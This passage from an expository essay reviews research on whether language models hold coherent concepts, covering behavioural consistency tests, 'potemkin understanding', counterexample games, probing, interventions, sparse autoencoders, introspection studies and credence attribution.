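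A program turned each set of answers into a similarity map. Suresh and colleagues then calculated the share of the variation in one map's distances that another map's distances could explain. A share of 1 means that the two maps have the same shape. They gave GPT-3 the same tasks.

| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
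| Choices and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

GPT-3's feature map accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the human ratings but less than half of that in GPT-3's own ratings. So a model's answers on one task can match people's answers more closely than they match its own answers on another task.

Most of the disagreement among GPT-3's maps came from the ratings. Its other two maps agreed with each other as well as the least similar pair of human maps did. GPT-3 may have had difficulty using a seven-point scale, which would be little evidence about its concepts of hammers and snakes. The human ratings were also averages over ten people, whereas GPT-3 seems to have rated each pair once, so chance affected its map more. Some of the questions were also odd. In about a quarter of randomly drawn choices, both options come from the category the target doesn't belong to. When the target was a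 shovel and the options were a caiman and a crocodile, one of Google's FLAN models replied "Dangerous" instead of choosing either.

The human figures come from different groups of people, so they show that the averages fit together, not that each person's answers do. Also, two maps that both separate tools from reptiles will resemble each other even if they differ on where lizards and snakes go.

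Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a conceptual "core" that stays the same across tasks, while a model's representation of a word depends on the surrounding text. But a representation can change with context and still carry the same information about what a hammer is for. When they had some models reason before answering, the maps became more coherent in only some of those models and never approached the human level. GPT-3 is long out of date, so these figures are no guide to current models. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* reports that one kind of internal representation in Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, predicted people's similarity judgments, categories and feature ratings, roughly as a common core would.

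### Defining a haiku and recognising one

Rating reptiles from 1 to 7 is an unfamiliar task for most people, but students often have to define and apply concepts in exams. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few exam questions are enough to test whether someone understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways.

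They represent an understanding of a concept as a function f, which they call an interpretation. It assigns 1 to each string of text that is a valid use of the concept and 0 to each that isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and the interpretations that people might have form a set, F. A keystone is a smallest set of strings, S, for which the following holds:

if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

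Suppose that people understand "haiku" in only three ways. Some correctly expect three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, some expect 5, 8 and 5, and some accept any poem of three lines. A teacher shows a student a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and asks whether it is a haiku. Only a student with the correct interpretation says no, so this one question is enough to show that the student understands the concept, which makes it a keystone. But a model might follow the correct rule except that it rejects every poem about snow. It would pass the teacher's test but misjudge every haiku about snow. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been only façades. Tests designed for people are valid for models only if models do not misunderstand concepts in ways that people never would.

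To look for such cases, they treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. Some of the poems used in these tasks came from competitions held after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorised them. The table shows how often each model failed the tasks after defining the concept correctly.

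| Model | Sorting | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates for sorting so that guessing would score 100 per cent, but the table gives the undoubled rates. The figures for producing have standard errors of about 9 points, so chance could explain most of the differences between models in that column.

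A model that fails these tests might have a consistent but mistaken concept, or its answers might conflict. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves in about 30 per cent of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, did so in about 2 per cent. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. That conclusion fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself but got half of the editing tasks wrong. A stable misconception, or some difficulty with editing, would better explain DeepSeek-R1's errors.

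In a more general test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded the answers. In one case Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked the answer wrong. To catch models that approve everything, the researchers also had them write slightly wrong answers and grade those. Overall, 31 per cent of the grades were not what they should have been. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But arithmetic slips and badly written questions would also count, and these are not misunderstandings of the concept. If half the answers were deliberately wrong, a model that approved everything would have an error rate of 50 per cent, not far from Gemini 2.0's 43 per cent.

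### Would people pass?

Mancoridis and colleagues say that such combinations of answers are "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. It argues that students often memorise a definition well enough to pass an exam but cannot apply it, so a correct definition does not guarantee understanding even in people. The post also criticises the study for having no human baseline, for doubling the figures, which makes them look worse, and for taking some examples of bias from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Still, it accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and its guess is that people would fail less than 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

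The complaint about doubling is fair, but the post also halves the error rates for producing and editing. Those had not been doubled, so the 40 per cent rates in those columns are real.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate two of the objections. They give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, such as explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme and then writing lines that don't rhyme. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required some correct sorting as well as a definition, and found that it predicted later success only slightly better than a definition alone. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. That standard is severe, because someone who is right 90 per cent of the time would meet it in about 35 per cent of attempts. A better answer to the critics would be to give the same tasks to people who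 had just defined the concept correctly.

People usually have the opposite problem with everyday concepts, which they can use better than they can explain. Naess's respondents disagreed widely about how to define truth, but nobody concludes that they lacked the concept. Models can also be better at using a concept than at explaining it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares a model's implicit grammatical knowledge with the knowledge shown in its answers to direct questions. In languages with the most training text, implicit knowledge was ahead by about 23 percentage points in small models and 4 in large ones.

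Whether a thinker finds it easier to define a word or to use it probably depends on how they learned it. Most people learn "vehicle" from examples and "slant rhyme" from a teacher or a book. A model has seen many definitions of both, and a model that only repeats text would define them correctly too. A correct definition is therefore almost as likely from a model that lacks the concept as from one that has it (a likelihood ratio close to 1). If the definition conflicts with how the model sorts examples, the model may only have repeated the definition from its training text. Conflicts between two tasks that both require using the concept, such as giving examples and recognising them, are stronger evidence about whether the model has it.

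### Newer models judge their own examples

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, repeated this kind of test with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 491 concepts. They corrected each score for guessing:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For a yes-or-no question, where chance agreement is 0.5, a model that agrees with itself 95 per cent of the time scores 0.9. When models had to give one example of a concept and then recognise it, they scored 0.89 on average. When they had to give a list of examples, the average fell to 0.60, and Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.91 to 0.42. A longer list gives the model more chances to find something wrong. In a similar test with lists of attributes, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed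 and strategically important, and then denied that the line had all the listed attributes.

GPT-4o, which had earlier contradicted itself in a third of cases, was one of the ten models behind the 0.89, and it too scored close to the maximum on several tests of this kind. Much of the difference must therefore come from the concepts and the wording of the tasks, rather than from progress in the models. Some of the remaining disagreement is due to sampling. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five times each, about 8 per cent of the results differed from the most common one for that test.

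A high score can also be misleading, because a model that accepts anything as an example will always accept its own examples. Mistral Large scored 0.64 with its own examples but −0.44, well below chance, with its own non-examples, as one would expect if it tended to accept anything. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

They also looked at medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed and found that the more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of them. The finding is based on ten models and becomes much weaker if the test for incomplete reasons, one of twelve, is left out. Within a single model, consistency about a concept did not predict mistakes about it. Still, the coherence criterion does not require a thinker to be right, so a doctor who always mistakes the same harmless rash for measles has a concept of measles,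 though a bad one.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models noticed when a technical term was used in the wrong context, but often accepted definitions with a part missing and rejected some correct ones. The paper attributes this to pretraining, which it says teaches only which words go together. That explanation comes close to the redescription fallacy, because it rests on inferring what a model can do from its training objective. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a model's judgment of a definition, including one it wrote.

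### Fifty rounds of counterexamples

Philosophers test a definition by looking for counterexamples, then repair it. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had models do the same for 20 concepts, including friend, weed, expert, lying and forgiving. A philosopher wrote a simple first definition for each concept. One copy of a model described a case the definition got wrong, another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated.

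Judges often accepted the counterexamples from the first rounds. For example, a model countered the definition "A game is an activity done for fun" with a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. Five human judges (Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students) accepted this, and so did Claude Opus 4.5, which judged the counterexamples for most of the study. In the chains where Opus both wrote and judged the counterexamples, it accepted 69 per cent of the first ones but at most 30 per cent from the sixth round on. Over all ten rounds, it accepted only 36 per cent of its own counterexamples.

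This may not be as serious a failure of coherence as it looks, because the instructions asked for a counterexample every time, even if the definition no longer had an obvious flaw. A person given the same instructions would end up making objections she didn't believe. The figure would be stronger evidence if the model had been allowed to answer that it found no counterexample.

Opus was also more lenient than the people. Of 60 counterexamples from early rounds, it accepted 60 per cent, while they accepted 32 per cent on average. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between Opus and one of the people, Opus accepted the counterexample. In one case, four of the five people answered that children's make-believe without fixed rules wasn't a game. Opus answered that it was, citing psychologists and ordinary usage. Opus may have been right about usage, since five people from one university are not a representative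 sample of English speakers.

Opus accepted more counterexamples than the people did, but it tended to favour the same ones. On a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of people scored between 0.10 and 0.38, and Opus scored between 0.23 and 0.46 when paired with each person. So the doubled acceptance rate comes mostly from a lower standard for what counts as a good objection, and is only weak evidence that Opus has different concepts of games or friends.

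In longer chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95, but their accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48 to 9 per cent. Many repairs therefore responded to problems that didn't exist, and the models tended to add another exception each time. Letting them see the earlier rounds made little difference. These results do not show that philosophers would do better in 50 quick rounds, because Opus was a lenient judge and no people were given the task.

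The definitions that Opus wrote by itself were steadier for some concepts than for others. Giving up resentment was part of nearly every definition of forgiving, whereas the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times in each chain of ten rounds. If Opus had one settled view of what makes an expert, it should not have changed its mind so often without new evidence. But there may be no such view to find. Wittgenstein argued that games have no single feature in common and are related only by overlapping similarities, like members of a family. If he was right, nobody's definition of a game will ever settle, however well they use the word. (Bernard Suits thought he was wrong and defended a definition.)

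### Lacking a concept and failing to apply it

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the subject but fails from anxiety. Researchers who study people allow for both possibilities. The paper argues that researchers who study models nearly always allow only for success without competence, so they discount a model's successes but treat its failures as evidence that it lacks competence.

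Models sometimes get right answers by using a shortcut. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses BERT, an early language model that was given the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another. It tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. That rule often gives the right answer, but by the same rule "The dog that chased the cat slept" would imply that the cat slept.

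Failures can mislead in the same way. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) says that a failure is evidence of a missing capacity only if no other explanation is equally good. Tasks about the letters in a word are hard for models because models receive text as tokens, not letters. Tasks about syllables and rhymes could be hard for the same reason, which puts some of the best-known potemkins in doubt. A model that defines an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fails to rhyme may know what the scheme is but be bad at telling how words sound. This explanation does not apply to failures in game theory, which does not involve sound.

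*Agentic Large Language Models* describes another failure that need not involve concepts, the reversal curse. A model may name a celebrity's parent correctly but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent's name. The model has trouble retrieving the fact in one direction, but that is no reason to think it lacks the concept of a parent.

Researchers can test such explanations by supplying what the model might be missing. *KLEAR* (2026) does this with Korean questions that need the same knowledge but differ in how hard it is to apply. When the questions included this knowledge, seven of the eight models got at least 83 per cent of the easier ones right. On the harder ones, accuracy ranged from 63 to 94 per cent, and telling the models how the knowledge applied raised it by another 3 to 15 points. Many of the errors the models made after receiving the knowledge were therefore failures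 to apply it.

Whether such a failure counts against having the concept again depends on the theory of concepts. If concepts are mental representations, a model may have one and fail to use it, but if they are abilities, regular failure means the model lacks the concept unless unusual obstacles explain the failure.

A related proposal is to look for competence in the probabilities a model gives to whole sentences and to treat its answers to questions as performance. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests this for knowledge of language. The method works well for grammar, because an ungrammatical sentence should be less probable than a similar grammatical one. It works less well for a sentence like "A skateboard is a vehicle", which might be improbable only because people seldom write it.

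The distinction could be used to dismiss every mistake as a performance error, so an explanation of this kind should predict where mistakes will occur. If tokens cause the mistakes, the model should do badly with rhyme and well with game theory. If the model has the right information but doesn't combine it, making its answers consistent should improve them. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) found some support for the second explanation. The models were deeply inconsistent, but a method that forced their answers to respect a hierarchy of concepts also brought those answers closer to human judgments. The thesis still concludes that models lack an important part of human-like understanding, because they did not produce this consistency themselves.

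### Four answers about a sledge

In an invented example, a researcher gives a model four tasks and gets answers that don't fit together:

| Task | Answer |
|---|---|
| Define "vehicle" | A thing made to carry people or goods from place to place |
| Sort some objects | Yes to cars, bicycles and wagons, no to sledges and rafts |
| Name 20 vehicles | Every one has wheels |
| Compare | A sledge is more like a bicycle than like a bookshelf |

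The model's definition of a vehicle includes sledges, but its sorting excludes them. A model that had a broad concept matching its definition, understood the questions and made no slips would have said yes to the sledge, so the results rule out that combination. Three other hypotheses remain possible. The model may have a narrow concept that covers only wheeled things, and have taken the definition from a dictionary. It may have the broad concept but take the sorting question to be about road vehicles. Or it may have no single concept and answer each kind of question with what people usually write in reply. The comparison doesn't help decide between these hypotheses, because a sledge is more like a bicycle than like a bookshelf whether or not it is a vehicle.

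To test the second hypothesis, the researcher asks whether a sledge is a vehicle "in the broadest sense of the word". The answer is still no. This makes it less likely that the model misread the question, though it may have ignored the added phrase.

She then invents 20 carriers with nonsense names, ten on wheels and ten on runners, and the model accepts nine of those on wheels and one of those on runners. If the model has the narrow concept and errs independently on each answer with probability 0.1, the probability of this result is about 0.39 × 0.39, or 0.15. If it has never read anything relevant and is guessing, the probability is about 0.0001, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 1,600 in favor of the narrow concept.

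The researcher also has to rule out a stronger alternative than guessing. People often write "wheels" near "vehicle", so a model without the concept might say yes whenever it sees "wheels". Such a model would have given the same answers, so the ratio against this hypothesis is about 1. The researcher therefore rewrites the descriptions so that the first ten objects roll on "four discs", while the other ten slide on runners but have a picture of a wheel painted on the side. If the model accepts the objects that roll, the narrow concept is the best remaining explanation, and the model's definition didn't come from that concept. If it accepts the objects with the painted wheel, its earlier success depended on the word "wheels".

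## Can looking inside the model confirm what its answers suggest?

Two models could both accept the objects that roll and reject the ones with the painted wheel, but compute these answers differently. One might represent whether a thing rolls and carries a load, and use that representation whenever it sorts vehicles, lists them or reasons about them. The other might have learned a separate method for each task, and these methods might just happen to agree on these objects. A researcher who has a model's weights can look for this difference by examining the computation that produces the answers.

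*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a study in which Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about everyday objects. In one, Jane ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and John later uses it on another spill. The question is whether the object is a mop. Like people, GPT-4 was less willing to call something a mop if there was a problem with its history, structure or use, and structure and use mattered more than history. We would expect this from a thinker with a small causal theory of what makes a mop work, but Musker and Pavlick declined to conclude that GPT-4 had such a theory because they had only its answers.

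### Reading information from a model's activity

As a model reads, it turns each token into a vector, and each layer of the network updates that vector using the tokens before it. These temporary vectors are the model's activity. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict something from them. To build one for vehicles, she records the activity while the model reads about many objects, labels each object as a vehicle or not, and has a program find weights that separate the two groups. She then tests the probe on new objects. The simplest kind adds up the numbers in the vector, h, after multiplying each by a weight, w:

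score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A positive score means "vehicle", and b sets the cutoff. Suppose the activity is only three numbers, the weights are 2, −1 and 0, and b is −1. If a car produces the activity (3, 1, 5), its score is 6 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 4. If a bookshelf produces (0, 2, 4), its score is 0 − 2 + 0 − 1 = −3.

In the best-known example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers could then use probes on its activity to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. Other researchers have used probes on Llama 2, a model trained only on text, to work out where cities are and when events happened.

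A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains the information, but the model may not use it. The Othello model's activity might have contained only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from that record. A very simple probe is less likely to do this. But even a simple probe may find information that plays no part in the model's answers, just as a doctor can estimate someone's age from an X-ray although people don't learn their age from their bones.

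### Changing the activity

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher edits the activity partway through the calculation, lets the network finish, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. In the three-number example, she could subtract the probe's weights from the car's activity, changing it from (3, 1, 5) to (1, 2, 5). The score falls from 4 to −1, so the probe no longer classifies the car as a vehicle. If the model also stops calling the car a vehicle, the representation probably contributes to its answers.

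Goldstein and Levinstein give an example from grammar. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If changing its representation of "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" more probable than "apples", the model was using that representation. In the Othello study, editing the representation of the board changed the predicted moves to fit the edited board, even when those moves were illegal in the actual game. A probe that had worked out the board by itself would not explain this result.

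The researcher also has to check what stays the same. A large enough edit can disrupt almost anything, so a changed answer about the car is weak evidence if the model also gets the car's colour wrong. In the example, the third number stays at 5, and if that number encodes the colour, the model should still report it correctly. Ideally, the edited model would stop calling the car a vehicle, leave it off a list of vehicles, and no longer infer that a ban on vehicles applies to it, while its other answers about the car stayed the same. If the model used a separate mechanism for each task, the edit would probably change only some of the three vehicle answers.

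Even when researchers find a representation that affects a model's outputs, the model may also use other mechanisms. Researchers later found that the Othello model also relied partly on a collection of rules of thumb. Similarly, a model could have a representation of vehicles and still answer some questions by repeating familiar sentences.

### Taking the activity apart

Probes and the edits based on them start with a category the researcher has chosen. Another approach is to break the model's activity into components and find out what each one responds to. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activity from a large set of components while using only a few at a time. Researchers have extracted thousands of interpretable components from Claude 3 Sonnet this way, including some for particular people, places, and errors in computer code. Many respond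 to the same subject in several languages and in pictures, so they are not tied to a single word.

Goldstein and Levinstein think this partly answers the worry that a probe finds patterns the model doesn't use, because the components come from the model's own activity and nobody has told the program what to look for. But the researcher still chooses how to divide the activity. The vector (3, 4), for instance, is three times (1, 0) plus four times (0, 1), but also five times (0.6, 0.8). A program designed to use fewer components will produce the second description, but finding out whether the model itself uses that direction as a single component still requires an intervention.

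Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, make a similar criticism. They argue that nobody has a clear criterion for when a component captures a concept, because the theoretical relation between a model's activity and human concepts is unclear. They propose one by assuming that hidden variables, such as a text's topic, tense or sentiment, generate the text. Under certain further conditions, they show that a model trained to predict the next token has activity of roughly this form:

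activity ≈ A × (logarithms of the concepts' probabilities, given the text) + b

Here A is a table of numbers that mixes the concepts together, and b is a constant vector. Recovering the concepts means undoing the mixture. This has many possible solutions, so Liu and colleagues also look for one in which only a few concepts are active at a time. They report that their method does better than sparse autoencoders on several models.

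This gives the components a clearer meaning, but only if the assumptions hold. One is that the text makes it almost certain which concepts apply, which is doubtful for "She walked to the bank" and for most sentences about skateboards. Liu and colleagues also define a concept as a variable that people can interpret, so their theory can't show that a model categorizes things as people do. A model might have a useful category that people have no name for.

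### Finding the word for a description

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* is one of the most detailed comparisons between a model's activity and human judgments. The main model was the base version of Llama 3 70B, so post-training cannot explain the results. The model had to produce the word that matched a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Descriptions avoid the ambiguity of a single word like "bat". The model gave the exact word intended about 80 per cent of the time with one worked example and about 89 per cent with 24.

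One test gave the model a description paired with a random string of letters, then asked it for the word matching that same description. When this was the only example, the model copied the string. As correct examples for other things were added, it gave the right word more often. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* treats this as evidence that the model infers a concept from its relations to others and doesn't just look the word up. But a model that had memorised a dictionary might do the same, since the added examples show that the task is to find the real word.

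The researchers then recorded the model's activity after each description and measured how similar that activity was for different things. The table compares these measurements with those from two older methods, one that gives each word a single vector and one that gives each sense of a word its own vector.

| Comparison with people | Llama 3 70B | Word vectors | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
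| Correlation with similarity ratings | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Odd one out of three | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Sorting into categories | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

Guessing would find the odd one out 33 per cent of the time, and because people disagree about the answers, no method can score above about 68 per cent. The model's score was a little over halfway between the two, but only about 3 percentage points higher than that of the sense vectors. People had made these choices from pictures, and the model did worst when people relied on colour or texture. Its activity was better at predicting people's ratings on particular scales, such as how fast or how large an animal is. The correlation with those ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations of category and feature.

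These results are good evidence that a model trained only on text can contain much of the information people use to compare and sort things. It is less certain whether the model uses that information to answer an ordinary question. According to the study, models do not necessarily draw on these representations when they generate text. The study also found that models whose activity was organised more like Llama's did better on other tests of language and reasoning, but larger models tended to be both better at those tests and more like Llama. The correlation therefore does not show that the shared organisation caused the better scores.

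*Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compares models with databases of facts instead of with people. The researchers represented thousands of common words as points, once using a language model and once using the links between entries in Wikidata, and then rotated one set of points to match the other. With the best model, the correct match was among the 50 nearest of 4,000 candidates for over 60 per cent of the words, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. Larger models generally matched better. The researchers conclude that the models partly understand language, but this goes further than the evidence, because they did not test whether the models use this arrangement of words.

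### What a model reports and what it predicts

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's answers with its internal workings without a probe, by reading its token probabilities. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy did this for grammar in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and read the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report perfectly on its own predictions, both methods would give the same probabilities.

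Hu and Levy tested six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families. The models' predictions usually showed at least as much knowledge of language as their answers, and the two differed more as the question became less like ordinary prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked whether newer models have any special access to their own predictions. They used 21 models and 1,048 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence was grammatical and the other was not, like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model's direct preference between two sentences was

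direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They measured its stated preference in eight ways, by asking which sentence was better English or whether each was acceptable. The models did well by both methods, and the largest did better when asked. But after correcting for chance, agreement between the two methods was only about 0.25 out of a possible 1.

Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's stated preferences fitted its own probabilities better than they fitted another model's. They included near-twins, trained in the same way from different random starting points, because a comparison with a very different model would mean little. They found no advantage for a model's own probabilities. They got the same result when models chose the next word in ordinary text, meaningless sentences and random strings of words, where they could not agree merely because they all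 knew the right answer.

The comparison between twins is less informative than the comparisons with less similar models. The twins' direct preferences were so alike that the study could not statistically distinguish the match from a perfect one, so a model with full access to its own probabilities might have predicted its twin's almost as well as its own. After adjusting for how similar two models' probabilities were, Song and colleagues still found no sign of self-knowledge. They accept that larger, closed models might do better. Felix Binder and colleagues had earlier reported that models could predict their own behaviour better than other models could, but only after being trained to do so.

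For concepts, the lesson is clearest for questions about words, such as "What does 'vehicle' mean?". A model's answer to that may have little to do with how it uses the word, as with Labov's Philadelphians. To answer "Is a skateboard a vehicle?", the model has to apply the word. A researcher can get closer still to ordinary use by giving the model an unfinished story in which a guard is enforcing a ban on vehicles and a girl arrives on a skateboard. She can then compare the model's probabilities that the guard stops the girl and that he waves her through. Guards in stories may behave oddly, so neither probability is the model's true opinion. But if the result differs from the model's direct answer, something other than the concept is influencing the story's continuation, the direct answer, or both.

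### Could most claims about a model's mind be false?

Researchers often describe a model as 75 per cent confident of something. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what such claims mean and whether anyone is in a position to make them. They argue that researchers literally mean that the model has a degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence. Researchers attribute confidence about films and history as well as about the next word, so the claims are not just shorthand for token probabilities. Many researchers also want models to be honest about their confidence, and distinguish that from imitating someone who is well informed about their own confidence, so the claims are not only about getting useful numbers out of the model.

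The claims could therefore be true. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that models have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. But they also think the claims could be generally false even if models have credences, because the methods for measuring credences may be unreliable.

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is to ask it. But its answer is partly determined by chance, so another run might give a different number. Repeating the question many times reveals the spread of answers, but that spread depends on the temperature and on whether the program excludes unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and excluding nothing. That removes the distortion these settings cause, but they point out that nobody has explained why the spread of answers should match the model's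 confidence.

The remaining method uses the probability of "Yes" after the question "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?". The difficulty is that this is the probability of a token, while a credence concerns a claim about the world. Keeling and Street try several rules for getting from one to the other:

1. The credence is the probability of "Yes". This ignores "yes", "sure" and "absolutely".
2. The credence is the total probability of all the words that mean yes. But some probability goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so the figures for yes and no don't add up to 1.
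3. The credence is the yes total as a share of the yes and no totals together, like the adjusted probability that Aher and colleagues use. This leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim.

They see no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.70 for "Yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably". They also point to the effect of wording, which was large in the insurance study.

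These objections count strongly against treating 0.75 as the model's exact credence, but less against treating it as a rough indication. A bathroom scale that is usually off by a kilogram can still show which of two people is heavier. Keeling and Street's more serious objection is that nobody has shown that the methods measure confidence at all.

Much of the argument carries over to concepts. "The model has the concept of a vehicle" is also a literal claim, and a whole body of research could make such claims and be wrong, either because models have no concepts or because the tests pick up something else. But claims about concepts are less exposed to the problems with exact measurement, because a concept doesn't have to equal any single number. It should appear as a pattern, such as a higher probability of "yes" for the sturdy version of an invented object than for the weak one. Changing the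 temperature can't change which of two answers is more probable, and comparing the two versions removes most of the effect of wording.

How strongly the more serious objection applies to sampled outputs depends on what a concept is. Keeling and Street treat credences as internal states that help to explain behaviour, so any measurement of credences could fail to track them. The same is true of concepts if they are mental representations. If a concept is an ability, as Dummett and Kenny held, a varied and demanding set of tests comes much closer to observing the concept itself.

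Evidence from inside the model can also be ambiguous. Probes can predict from a model's activity, better than chance, whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street argue that this could happen even if the activity reflected something like desires, as long as the model tended to "want" true things. Similarly, a probe for vehicles might respond to anything people mention in connection with roads. Testing it on rafts and traffic lights would help show whether it detects vehicles or things associated with roads.

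### Representations a model can put into words

In 2026 Anthropic published a method for finding internal representations that a model is ready to express in words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. The researchers measure how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the activity at the last layer, and average this over a thousand texts:

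J = average of (change in final activity ÷ small change in activity at this layer)

J, combined with the step that turns final activity into token scores, gives a direction in the activity for each token. Activity in the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely, across many contexts, to produce "soccer" now or later. The averaging is meant to separate the model's general tendency to use a word from what a particular text requires.

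In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the activity linked to "soccer" with the activity linked to "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". To test whether swapping other activity would work as well, they recorded the model's activity when it was asked to talk about a given thing and separated the part the lens could read from the rest. The readable part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

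This is strong evidence about which activity controls the model's reports, but the result is partly built in because the method selects directions by their effect on words. The wider effects are more interesting for research on concepts. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in this part of the model, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A single representation that supports many different inferences is much closer to a concept than a link between two words.

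The same work shows why a word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding representation. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked only for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model read the same passage. The model used the grammatical category in answering both questions.

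When the researchers suppressed the activity that the lens can read, the model still wrote fluent, grammatical sentences but struggled with more complex reasoning. This might explain what Song and colleagues found. If models handle most grammar in activity that they can't readily put into words, their stated judgments about grammar would draw on something else. This is a guess, because the two studies used different models. In its basic form, the lens also finds directions only for single tokens, and many concepts, such as the day after tomorrow, take several tokens to express.

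### How a feature gets its name

All these methods depend on usage at some point. A researcher trains a probe on examples that people have sorted. She names a component from a sparse autoencoder after reading the texts that activate it, and with the Jacobian lens she names a direction by the word it makes more likely. If usage misleads her about the concept, the name may mislead her in the same way. For example, a probe trained on Tobia's survey answers would be fitted to whatever predicts those answers, including any effect of his questionnaire.

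Internal evidence is still useful despite this circularity. Early thermometer makers had to check their instruments against what felt hot and cold, but a good thermometer could later show that a cellar stays at nearly the same temperature all year, even though it feels warm in winter and cool in summer. Similarly, a researcher can name a feature using one set of texts and then test it on predictions she didn't use to name it. If editing a feature she found using the model's answers to sorting questions also changes what the model infers from a ban on vehicles, she has learned something that wasn't in the original answers.

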